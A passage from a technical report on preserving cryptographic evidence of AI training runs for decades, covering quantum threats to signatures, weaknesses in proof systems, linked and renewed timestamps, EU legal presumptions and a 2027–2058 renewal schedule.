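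Reducing the number of gates in each run may therefore help more. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a published design with 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million gates, well below the March figure of 70 million gates. It divides the attack into 102 shorter runs of 11.9 million gates each and combines the results on an ordinary computer. This takes almost nine times as much quantum computation as three attempts with the original design, but each run can succeed on a machine with a higher error rate, which would suit a patient forger.

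Guang and colleagues also show that, within their budget for total work, splitting alone can shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86. They achieved a factor of 3.87 by also making the arithmetic more efficient.

### From estimates to dates

Today's best quantum processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits, according to Cain and colleagues. Researchers have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms and have trapped 6,100 without computing on them. Oratomic's design needs about 24 times as many working qubits as the largest of these error-corrected experiments used.

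Counting qubits is a poor way to predict how soon a 256-bit attack will be possible. Babbush and colleagues expect progress to come in jumps, as engineers solve one scaling problem after another. A team that has solved them all might need little time to get from a 32-bit demonstration to a 256-bit attack, so small public demonstrations are not a reliable early warning.

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, surveys experts every year. In 2024, 32 experts estimated the chance that by 2034 a quantum computer will be able to break a 2,048-bit RSA key within a day. Their average was 19% to 34%, depending on how one interprets their answers. The survey predates the 2026 estimates, and its question excludes slower machines and those that can break only elliptic-curve keys, both of which would be useful to someone forging attestations.

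Governments and companies have set dates for replacing vulnerable cryptography. The Block gives Google's target as 2029 and Ethereum's as December 2029.

| Organisation | Date | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2029 | Complete its own migration |
| Ethereum | December 2029 | Full post-quantum security |
| Australian Signals Directorate | End of 2030 | Stop using RSA and elliptic curves |
| EU member states, 2025 roadmap | End of 2030 and 2035 | Protect high-risk uses first, then as many others as feasible |
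| UK National Cyber Security Centre | 2031 and 2035 | Move the most important systems first, then all of them |
| NIST, 2024 draft | 2030 and 2035 | Phase out 2,048-bit RSA, then disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures |

These dates are precautions, not forecasts of when a break will happen, and they apply to new signatures. An attestation from 2027 keeps its elliptic-curve signature even if Intel quickly changes its later products.

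The break may also be discovered some time after it happens. Babbush and colleagues think the first machine of this kind might be revealed by thefts on a blockchain before anyone announces it. Coinbase's advisory board estimates that about 7 million bitcoin are at addresses with visible public keys, according to The Block. If nobody has taken those coins by 2034, a court could treat that as some evidence that criminals had no such machine by then. It would be weak evidence about governments, which would have good reason to leave the coins alone and keep the machine secret.

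### False proofs from the Fiat–Shamir method

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, January 2025) describes an attack on proofs that combine the Fiat–Shamir method with GKR, a common proof protocol. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the auditor's random questions with the output of a hash function.

The method is supposed to stop a prover from preparing false answers to questions it already knows. The three researchers wrote a program that calculates the same hash function as part of its own work. Its intermediate values can then contain the numbers that satisfy the coming questions, so the checker accepts a false result. The attack works whichever hash function the designer chooses.

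They also showed that an attacker can rewrite any program so that it gives the same output as before for every input, but the attacker can prove a false output for it. Testing a program's outputs is therefore not enough, and somebody has to examine its code.

The attack applies to a protocol that companies used, so it was more serious than a loss of safety margin. But the attacker has to choose the program being proved, and nobody is known to have forged a proof in a deployed system this way. Designers can block the published attack by choosing a hash function too complex for that program to compute.

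Training proofs are an awkward case because the developer usually writes the training program and has the most to gain from a forgery. In the design of Peigné and colleagues, the developer even keeps its training procedure private, but the proofs are not GKR proofs, so the attack doesn't apply directly. Kaizen's proofs belong to the GKR family, and Kaizen also checks earlier proofs inside later ones, which involves the hash function. Nobody has shown that Kaizen's proofs can be forged, but a court should want an independent expert to have approved the exact program before the training run.

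### Conjectures behind hash-based proofs

The verifier of a hash-based proof samples random positions to test whether the committed values come from a low-degree polynomial. More samples make the proof safer but longer, so designers want to use as few as possible.

Mathematicians have proved that when a prover extends its table to four times its original length, each sample roughly halves a cheat's chance of escaping detection. Many designers relied on a conjecture that each sample cuts that chance to a quarter of its previous value. Limiting the chance to 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> takes about 100 samples under the proven rule and only 50 under the conjecture.

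*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved the strongest forms of the conjecture, and other researchers reached similar results at about the same time. The counterexamples are close to the limit that the conjecture allowed. In practice, these results probably reduce security by only a few bits, and nobody has used them to produce a false proof against a deployed system.

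In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation responded by asking teams building proof systems for Ethereum to rely less on conjectures and reach 100 bits of proven security by May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of 2026. The teams can do this by taking more samples or extending the table further.

The proven rule is the better choice for evidence that has to last 31 years. If someone found an attack as strong as the proven rule allows, they could forge a proof with 50 samples in about 2<sup>50</sup> attempts, which would take 13 days at a billion attempts per second. Nobody can add samples to a finished proof in 2040, but using 100 samples in 2027 would at most double the size of a file of a few hundred kilobytes.

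### How far to trust Poseidon

Developers need hash functions inside training proofs as well as outside them, for example to prove that a training step used the committed data. SHA-256, the most common hash function, takes a lot of computation to prove because it operates on individual bits. In 2019, Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues published an alternative called Poseidon, which works directly on the large numbers that proof systems use and takes roughly a hundredth of the computation to prove. Researchers therefore propose it for training commitments.

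A common version of Poseidon processes three numbers in 65 rounds. Each round adds constants, raises one or all of the numbers to the fifth power, and mixes the results. An attacker can write this as a system of polynomial equations and try to solve it. Each round makes the equations much harder to solve, so security depends on using enough rounds. The designers calculated the minimum number of rounds needed to resist every attack they knew of and added a margin.

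In 2023 Ashur, Buschman and Mahzoun showed that the designers had been too optimistic about one kind of algebraic attack, and some programmers have since accounted for it when calculating the number of rounds. The Ethereum Foundation has paid researchers for breaking versions with fewer rounds. Researchers have again reduced the safety margin, but by late 2026 no public attack appeared to break a deployed system or the full original function at its recommended settings.

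Poseidon's record is good but short. Researchers took 12 years to find two files with the same MD5 hash, and 22 years to find two with the same SHA-1 hash. Poseidon is seven years old and will be 39 by the end of a latent-injury case in 2058. A developer that uses it inside a proof should also publish SHA-256 hashes of the same files in 2027. If Poseidon fails, an expert with access to the files can still check them against the SHA-256 hashes.

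New public-key methods can fail suddenly too. SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, had survived years of public review in NIST's selection process when Castryck and Decru broke it in 2022. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on an ordinary processor. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that researchers should study quantum attacks on the new methods as intensively as they have studied Shor's algorithm. A signature built only from hash functions seems the safest choice when it has to last for decades, though it is larger.

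### Break dates and the 2027 run

The experts' answers give a rough estimate of the risk to the running example. The table below assumes that the yearly chance of a suitable quantum computer arriving is the same after 2034 as in the ten years before. This probably understates the risk to undated evidence, because quantum computers are improving and should break elliptic-curve keys before RSA keys.

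| Last date on which somebody checks the evidence | Chance of a suitable machine, lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2040, the running example | 29% | 49% |
| 2043, ordinary injury case | 33% | 55% |
| 2049, agreement like New START | 41% | 65% |
| 2058, latent-injury case | 51% | 76% |

An undated elliptic-curve attestation is therefore a poor choice for any of these cases, even if its key never leaks. So is a Groth16 or KZG training proof. SHA-256 commitments and hash-based proofs with proven settings have no comparable deadline.

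The result is much better if the developer had the evidence timestamped in 2027. The largest quantum computers of 2026 are so far from the required size that almost certainly nobody could break a 256-bit key in 2027, including a dishonest developer with a large budget, so B is later than E for everyone. Quantum computers are therefore a smaller threat to timestamped attestations than key extraction, which an owner can carry out before the run with cheap equipment.

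Undiscovered mathematical flaws are harder to date. The weakness in Zcash's parameters existed for well over a year before Gabizon noticed it, and the Fiat–Shamir attack exploits a property that GKR proofs had when developers first deployed them. A developer that secretly knew of a similar flaw in 2027 could forge a training proof and have it timestamped the same day. Someone would first have to find a flaw that other specialists had missed, whereas a developer can extract an Intel attestation key by following published instructions.

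## Whether timestamps and renewal can preserve evidence through a break

A timestamp from 2027 protects an elliptic-curve attestation against someone with a quantum computer only if they can't forge the timestamp too. They could forge it if the timestamping service signed it with RSA or elliptic curves. A developer can avoid this problem by using timestamps that depend only on hash functions, or by adding a new timestamp before anyone can forge the old one. Cryptographers worked out both methods in the early 1990s.

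### Timestamps that a dishonest service can't backdate

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) first considers a service that keeps a copy of every file and records when it arrived. The service would see the contents of every file, would need space to store the copies, and might lose some of them. It could also record a false date as a favour to a customer.

A customer can send a timestamping service a hash instead of the file, which keeps the file private and takes less space. The service adds the time, signs the result and returns it, so the customer keeps the evidence and the service has no records to lose. Most commercial timestamps still work this way, but the service can sign any date, including a false one.

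Haber and Stornetta's remedy was to link the timestamps. The certificate for request number n contains the time, the customer's number, the submitted hash and some linking information from the previous request:

L<sub>n</sub> = (t<sub>n−1</sub>, id<sub>n−1</sub>, y<sub>n−1</sub>, H(L<sub>n−1</sub>)).

Here t is the time, id identifies the customer, y is the submitted hash and H is a hash function. L<sub>n</sub> includes a hash of L<sub>n−1</sub>, so it fixes the whole sequence of earlier requests. The service also tells each customer who made the next request.

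Suppose the developer's archive was request 5,000 in 2027, and in 2033 the service agrees to substitute a different archive. The customer who made request 5,001 already has a certificate containing the original hash. A suspicious court can ask that customer for it, then check with the next customer, and so on. The service also can't give a file a future date, because it doesn't know which hashes customers will submit next month. It could only cheat by preparing a chain of false requests longer than the court is willing to check.

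Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme without a central service, in which the file's hash determines which k people on a public list must sign it as witnesses. To get a false date, a developer has to keep altering the file until the hash picks only accomplices. If a fraction ε of the people on the list are accomplices, this takes (1/ε)<sup>k</sup> attempts on average. With 10% accomplices and five witnesses, a computer can make the required 100,000 attempts in a moment. With 500 witnesses, it would take about 10<sup>23</sup> attempts even if 90% of the list were accomplices. A quantum computer could still break the witnesses' signatures.

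A timestamping service can publish hashes instead of signing them. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes a service that hashes its customers' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root hash remains. The service prints the root in a newspaper, which libraries keep on microfilm. A customer whose file was one of a million needs to save only 20 other hashes to recompute the root. According to *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and has printed its hashes in the New York Times.

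To check such a timestamp in 2058, a court needs the file, the 20 hashes and an old newspaper. The check doesn't rely on secret keys or signatures, so stolen keys and signatures forged with a quantum computer can't undermine it.

Public logs do much the same online. The operator adds each entry to a growing tree of hashes and regularly signs the root. Anyone who saved an earlier root can check that the operator has only added entries since then. If the operator's signature later becomes forgeable, copies of the root that several independent organisations saved in 2027 can serve the same purpose as the newspaper.

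Haber and Stornetta point out that if timestamping is part of making a file, the timestamp gives the earliest date the file could have been made as well as the latest. A developer could do this during training by using the newest root in a public log as the seed for shuffling the next 1,000 steps' data, then timestamping the checkpoint at the end. In a two-month run of 100,000 steps, each 1,000-step block would take about 14 hours. Nobody could compute a block before its seed appeared, so a developer faking a run would have to compute it at the pace of a real one.

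### Adding new timestamps to old ones

Signed timestamps can also outlast their cryptography if someone renews them in time. Bayer and colleagues describe using a better method to timestamp a document together with its old timestamp certificate. If this is done before anyone can forge the old certificate, that certificate must be genuine, and a checker can keep relying on its date after the old method fails.

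Let E<sub>0</sub> be the date of the first timestamp and E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub> and so on the dates of the renewals. Let B<sub>0</sub>, B<sub>1</sub> and so on be the dates from which someone could forge each of them. The sequence is sound if

E<sub>1</sub> < B<sub>0</sub>, E<sub>2</sub> < B<sub>1</sub>, and so on, up to V < B<sub>n</sub>,

where V is the date of the check and n is the number of renewals.

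Suppose a 2027 timestamp can be forged from 2035 onward, but the developer renews it in 2029 with a method that stays secure until 2050. The developer renews again in 2044 with a method that is still secure in 2058. A court in 2058 starts from the newest timestamp, which shows that the 2029 one existed by 2044. Nobody could forge the 2029 timestamp by then, so it is genuine. The 2029 timestamp in turn shows that the 2027 one existed by 2029, before anyone could forge it, so the 2027 timestamp is also genuine.

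Haber and Stornetta mentioned renewal in 1991 but, as the 1992 paper acknowledges, wrongly thought it was enough to renew the certificate without the document. The certificate contains only the document's hash under the old hash function, so if somebody later finds a second document with the same hash, the certificate and all its renewals fit both documents. The new timestamp therefore has to cover the document itself, under a hash function that is still secure.

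A developer that secretly knew in 2027 how to make two files with the same hash could have prepared two training records and waited to see which one it needed. Rehashing the files in 2039 would force it to choose one, but only after it had been able to use either for twelve years.

### Evidence records

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) made renewal an internet standard, partly for archives that have to keep signed data for 30 years or more. An evidence record contains all the timestamps for a group of files, in order, with the information needed to check them. The standard defines two kinds of renewal.

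- Timestamp renewal replaces a signature that is about to become unsafe or a certificate that is about to expire. The archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one for it, without opening the files.
- Hash-tree renewal replaces a hash function that is about to become unsafe. The archive has to read every file again and hash it under the new function, together with all the earlier timestamps.

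Timestamp renewal and hash-tree renewal both take very little time for an attestation. For a training record, hash-tree renewal requires reading 486 terabytes of checkpoints and 60 terabytes of data, which takes just over six days at one gigabyte per second.

The larger difficulty is that an inspecting state holding only hash commitments can't rehash the files, because it doesn't have them. If SHA-256 weakened, the inspected state would have to open its archive and calculate the old and new hashes together, on computers that both sides had reason to trust. An agreement should make this compulsory, because otherwise the inspected state could refuse and wait for its old commitments to become useless.

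Hash-tree renewal also leaves out any file that the developer has deleted, without affecting the others.

If the developer timestamps encrypted files, it can't switch to stronger encryption later without changing the bits that the timestamp covers. Gondrom and colleagues add that someone may be able to find a different key that decrypts the same file to something else. It would be safer to timestamp hashes of the unencrypted files, with a random number added to each.

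Gondrom and colleagues recommend storing certificates and revocation lists inside the timestamp. The standard also provides another place to store them, but no timestamp covers them there.

Software for this already exists. The documentation for Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, includes *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, which describes functions for both kinds of renewal.

The records are small. *MoPS* (Weinert, Demirel and colleagues, 2017) simulated a century of renewals with certificates that last two years and two changes of hash function. The evidence record for a single document grew to 680 kilobytes, or about 14 kilobytes per timestamp, and took 1.3 seconds to check. A record covering 100 documents reached 1,609 kilobytes. The simulation used RSA with increasingly long keys until after 2084, which now looks unrealistic, but the sizes are still a useful guide.

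Weinert and colleagues also tested a method in which a notary checks the old timestamp and replaces it with a new one that keeps the original date. After a century this took only 9 kilobytes. But the 671 kilobytes saved don't justify the risk, because a court would have to trust every notary in the sequence. Any of them could have entered an earlier date, and the previous timestamps are gone.

### What European courts presume

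The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation requires courts in every member state to presume that a "qualified" timestamp, issued by a supervised provider, has the correct date and that the file hasn't changed since, unless the other party proves otherwise. Courts may also consider ordinary timestamps, but without this presumption.

Independent assessors audit qualified providers at least every two years. If a provider breaches its duties and someone suffers damage, the law presumes that the provider acted deliberately or carelessly unless it can show otherwise. This gives a provider good reason not to sign false dates.

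The regulation also created qualified preservation services, which keep signatures trustworthy after their cryptography becomes outdated. These services cover only qualified signatures and seals (a seal is a company's equivalent of a signature). The signature on an enclave attestation is neither, because the chip makes it with a manufacturer's key. But the developer could put its own qualified seal on the whole archive and have the service preserve that seal.

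A 2024 amendment added qualified archiving services for any electronic data. As long as the provider keeps files in such an archive, courts must presume that they are intact and come from the stated source. Such an archive would suit an attestation and its supporting files. A developer is less likely to hand over 546 terabytes of commercially secret data, but it could deposit a list of hashes of that data.

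A presumption doesn't remove the need for renewal. If the opponent shows that anyone could forge a provider's signatures by 2040, a court has little reason to keep relying on an old signature. Germany's trust services law requires new protection for qualified signatures and timestamps, where necessary, before their security declines. In a dispute with a state outside the EU, the presumption has no legal force, so only the cryptography and the independent copies count.

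### Kao's plan for AI audit records

In *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, Kao (2025) considers how companies could protect old records of AI use in hospitals, drug development and finance. Kao's employer, Codebat Technologies, develops a platform that produces such records. The company has patent applications pending and has not released the code, so outsiders can't repeat the paper's tests on the same software.

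Each record describes one job, such as a risk prediction for a patient. It has eight 32-byte fields, including the enclave measurement, a link to the previous record, and hashes of the model, code, input and output. A 64-byte elliptic-curve signature brings the record to 320 bytes. The same format could describe a training job.

Kao sets out three ways to move these records to post-quantum signatures.

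| Pattern | What the operator does | What an auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid signatures | Gives each new record an old-style and a post-quantum signature | The existing system |
| Re-signing | Signs each old record again with a post-quantum key | That the operator re-signed honestly and that nobody had altered the log |
| Anchoring | Puts a batch of old records in a hash tree and signs the root | That the operator built the tree honestly |

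The main drawback is the extra space. ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum signature that NIST standardised in 2024, takes 3,309 bytes, so the record grows to about 3.6 kilobytes. With SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, it grows to 8.1 kilobytes. SLH-DSA is also much slower, producing about five signatures a second on one processor core, compared with 5,000 for ML-DSA-65.

Kao estimates that re-signing ten million records with ML-DSA-65 would take one core 34 minutes. Anchoring 100 million records in batches of 4,096 would require 24,415 signatures and under five seconds of signing, plus the time to hash the records. Kao calculated these times from published benchmarks and didn't carry out a migration. For a training run with a handful of attestations, the time needed would be negligible with either method.

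The paper also proves, in three theorems, that an attacker with a quantum computer can't forge a record, use one record for two different events, or produce two conflicting logs with the same final hash. The theorems assume that the hash function and the post-quantum signature are secure and that the signing key stays inside trusted hardware. Kao explicitly leaves out side-channel attacks, which extract keys by observing things like power use or memory traffic.

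The forgery proof has a small gap. Its definition of forgery includes a second valid signature on the same record, but its stated assumption rules out only forged signatures on new messages. Assuming a slightly stronger kind of signature would close the gap. Even without that change, a second signature on a true record would be unlikely to mislead a court.

Kao's theorems apply only to records that had a post-quantum signature from the start. For old records, Kao describes the patterns and their trust requirements but doesn't prove that they work. Kao suggests re-signing inside an enclave or a dedicated security module, which again relies on hardware to protect the key. An operator that extracts the post-quantum key can sign a false record and claim to have re-signed a genuine one.

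A re-signed record also doesn't show when it was re-signed. Suppose a developer forges an old record in 2036 with a quantum computer, adds a post-quantum signature and claims to have added the signature in 2030. The signature would look the same as one really made in 2030. An outside timestamp from 2030 would establish the date, but a developer that has one doesn't need to re-sign its records.

### A schedule from 2027 to 2058

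The schedule below would protect the evidence in the running example for the 31 years of a latent-injury case. The developer keeps two evidence records that use different hash functions and timestamping services. The schedule assumes that the services' certificates last at least six years, so renewing every five years leaves some margin.

| Date | Step | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, before the run | Timestamp the chips' identities, the seed and the training settings | SHA-256 in one record and SHA3-256, which has a different internal design, in the other; RSA or elliptic-curve signatures |
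| 2027, end of the run | Timestamp the whole archive and publish both root hashes in a public log and a newspaper | The same |
| 2029 | Timestamp renewal | ML-DSA signatures from one service, SLH-DSA from the other |
| 2034 | Timestamp renewal | The same, or their successors |
| 2039 | Hash-tree renewal of all files | SHA-512 in one record and SHA3-512 in the other; new signatures |
| 2044, 2049 and 2054 | Timestamp renewal | Whatever cryptographers then recommend |
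| 2058 | The court checks both records | The timestamps from 2054 are still valid |

The 2029 renewal is the most urgent because it protects the archive before a quantum computer is likely to exist. If no suitable service offers post-quantum timestamps by then, the developer can rely on the published hashes and renew as soon as one does.

Nothing suggests that SHA-256 will fail by 2039. But rehashing requires the complete archive, and a developer that waits for a warning may find that some of its disks no longer work. It could rehash the files when it moves them to new storage, since both tasks require reading every file.

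The developer would collect 16 timestamps, 2 before the run and 14 afterwards. Post-quantum signatures are larger than those in the MoPS simulation, but even at 100 kilobytes per timestamp, the total would be only 1.6 megabytes. The 546-terabyte training record, if the developer keeps one, would take up almost all the storage.

The hard part is getting someone to do the renewals. By 2044 the people who set up the archive may have retired, and the developer may have new owners who see no reason to maintain evidence that could be used against them. But timestamp renewal doesn't require the files, so a regulator, an insurer or the other party to an agreement could do it with copies of the evidence records. Only the 2039 rehash, which does require the files, needs the developer's cooperation.

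### Missed renewals, secret breaks and dishonest services

Suppose the developer skips the 2029 renewal and never published its hashes. In 2033 a quantum computer becomes able to forge the 2027 timestamps, and in 2034 the developer adds a post-quantum timestamp. Later renewals all go as planned, but E<sub>1</sub> is later than B<sub>0</sub>, so the court can be sure only that the archive existed in 2034. That is too late for the attestation, because its key leaked in 2032. Nothing the developer does after 2034 can prove that the archive existed earlier.

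A hash-based proof would lose less of its value as evidence, because nobody could forge it in 2034 if its hash function were still secure. A verifier could also still check a training record by recomputing it, although a dishonest developer would have had seven more years to fabricate the record.

Sometimes a missed renewal breaks the rules without weakening the evidence. If a timestamping service's certificate expired in 2033 before the record was renewed, but nobody could yet forge the service's signatures, software that follows the standard will reject the record. A court could still accept it after hearing from an expert.

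A secret break is more dangerous because the sequence looks sound. Suppose again that the developer's first renewal is in 2034, but a government has secretly had a suitable quantum computer since 2032. The government could write a false archive in 2033, forge a 2027 timestamp for it and get an honest service to renew the timestamp in 2034. A court would then have two archives, each with an apparently valid timestamp from 2027.

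Gondrom and colleagues warn that people may learn only afterwards that an algorithm was unsafe or a service untrustworthy. They recommend keeping at least two evidence records that use different hash functions and come from timestamp services with different signature algorithms. A developer could follow this advice in 2027 by using one RSA service and one elliptic-curve service, but the same quantum computer would break both. The newspaper gives much better protection because it doesn't rely on signatures. Renewing in 2029 with a post-quantum timestamp would also work, since a forger in 2033 couldn't fake that timestamp.

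A dishonest service can sign a false date with its own key without breaking anything, so for a developer that has bribed it, B<sub>0</sub> is the day the service opened. Using two services helps only if the developer doesn't choose them, because a dishonest developer would choose two that it could bribe. A regulator could assign them, or the file's hash could select them from a long list, as in Haber and Stornetta's witness scheme.

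Publication limits this fraud too. If a service prints its root hash every week, it can't add a new file to a week whose printed root is already in libraries. It could still give a file a false time within the current week, but this hardly matters when the question is whether a report dates from 2027 or 2033.

A simpler option is for rival states to each run their own timestamping service and stamp the same archive. Each government can then rely on its own timestamp without trusting the other's. A third state would be misled only if the two worked together or one corrupted the other's service.

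Even a perfect sequence of timestamps can't make a false report good evidence, because renewal only preserves the value the report had as evidence on the day of its first timestamp. A developer could sign a false report in 2027 with an extracted attestation key and then honestly follow the whole renewal schedule. In 2058 the court would have two complete evidence records, a matching hash in an old newspaper and a legal presumption that correctly dates the report to 2027, but the report's compute total would still be false.
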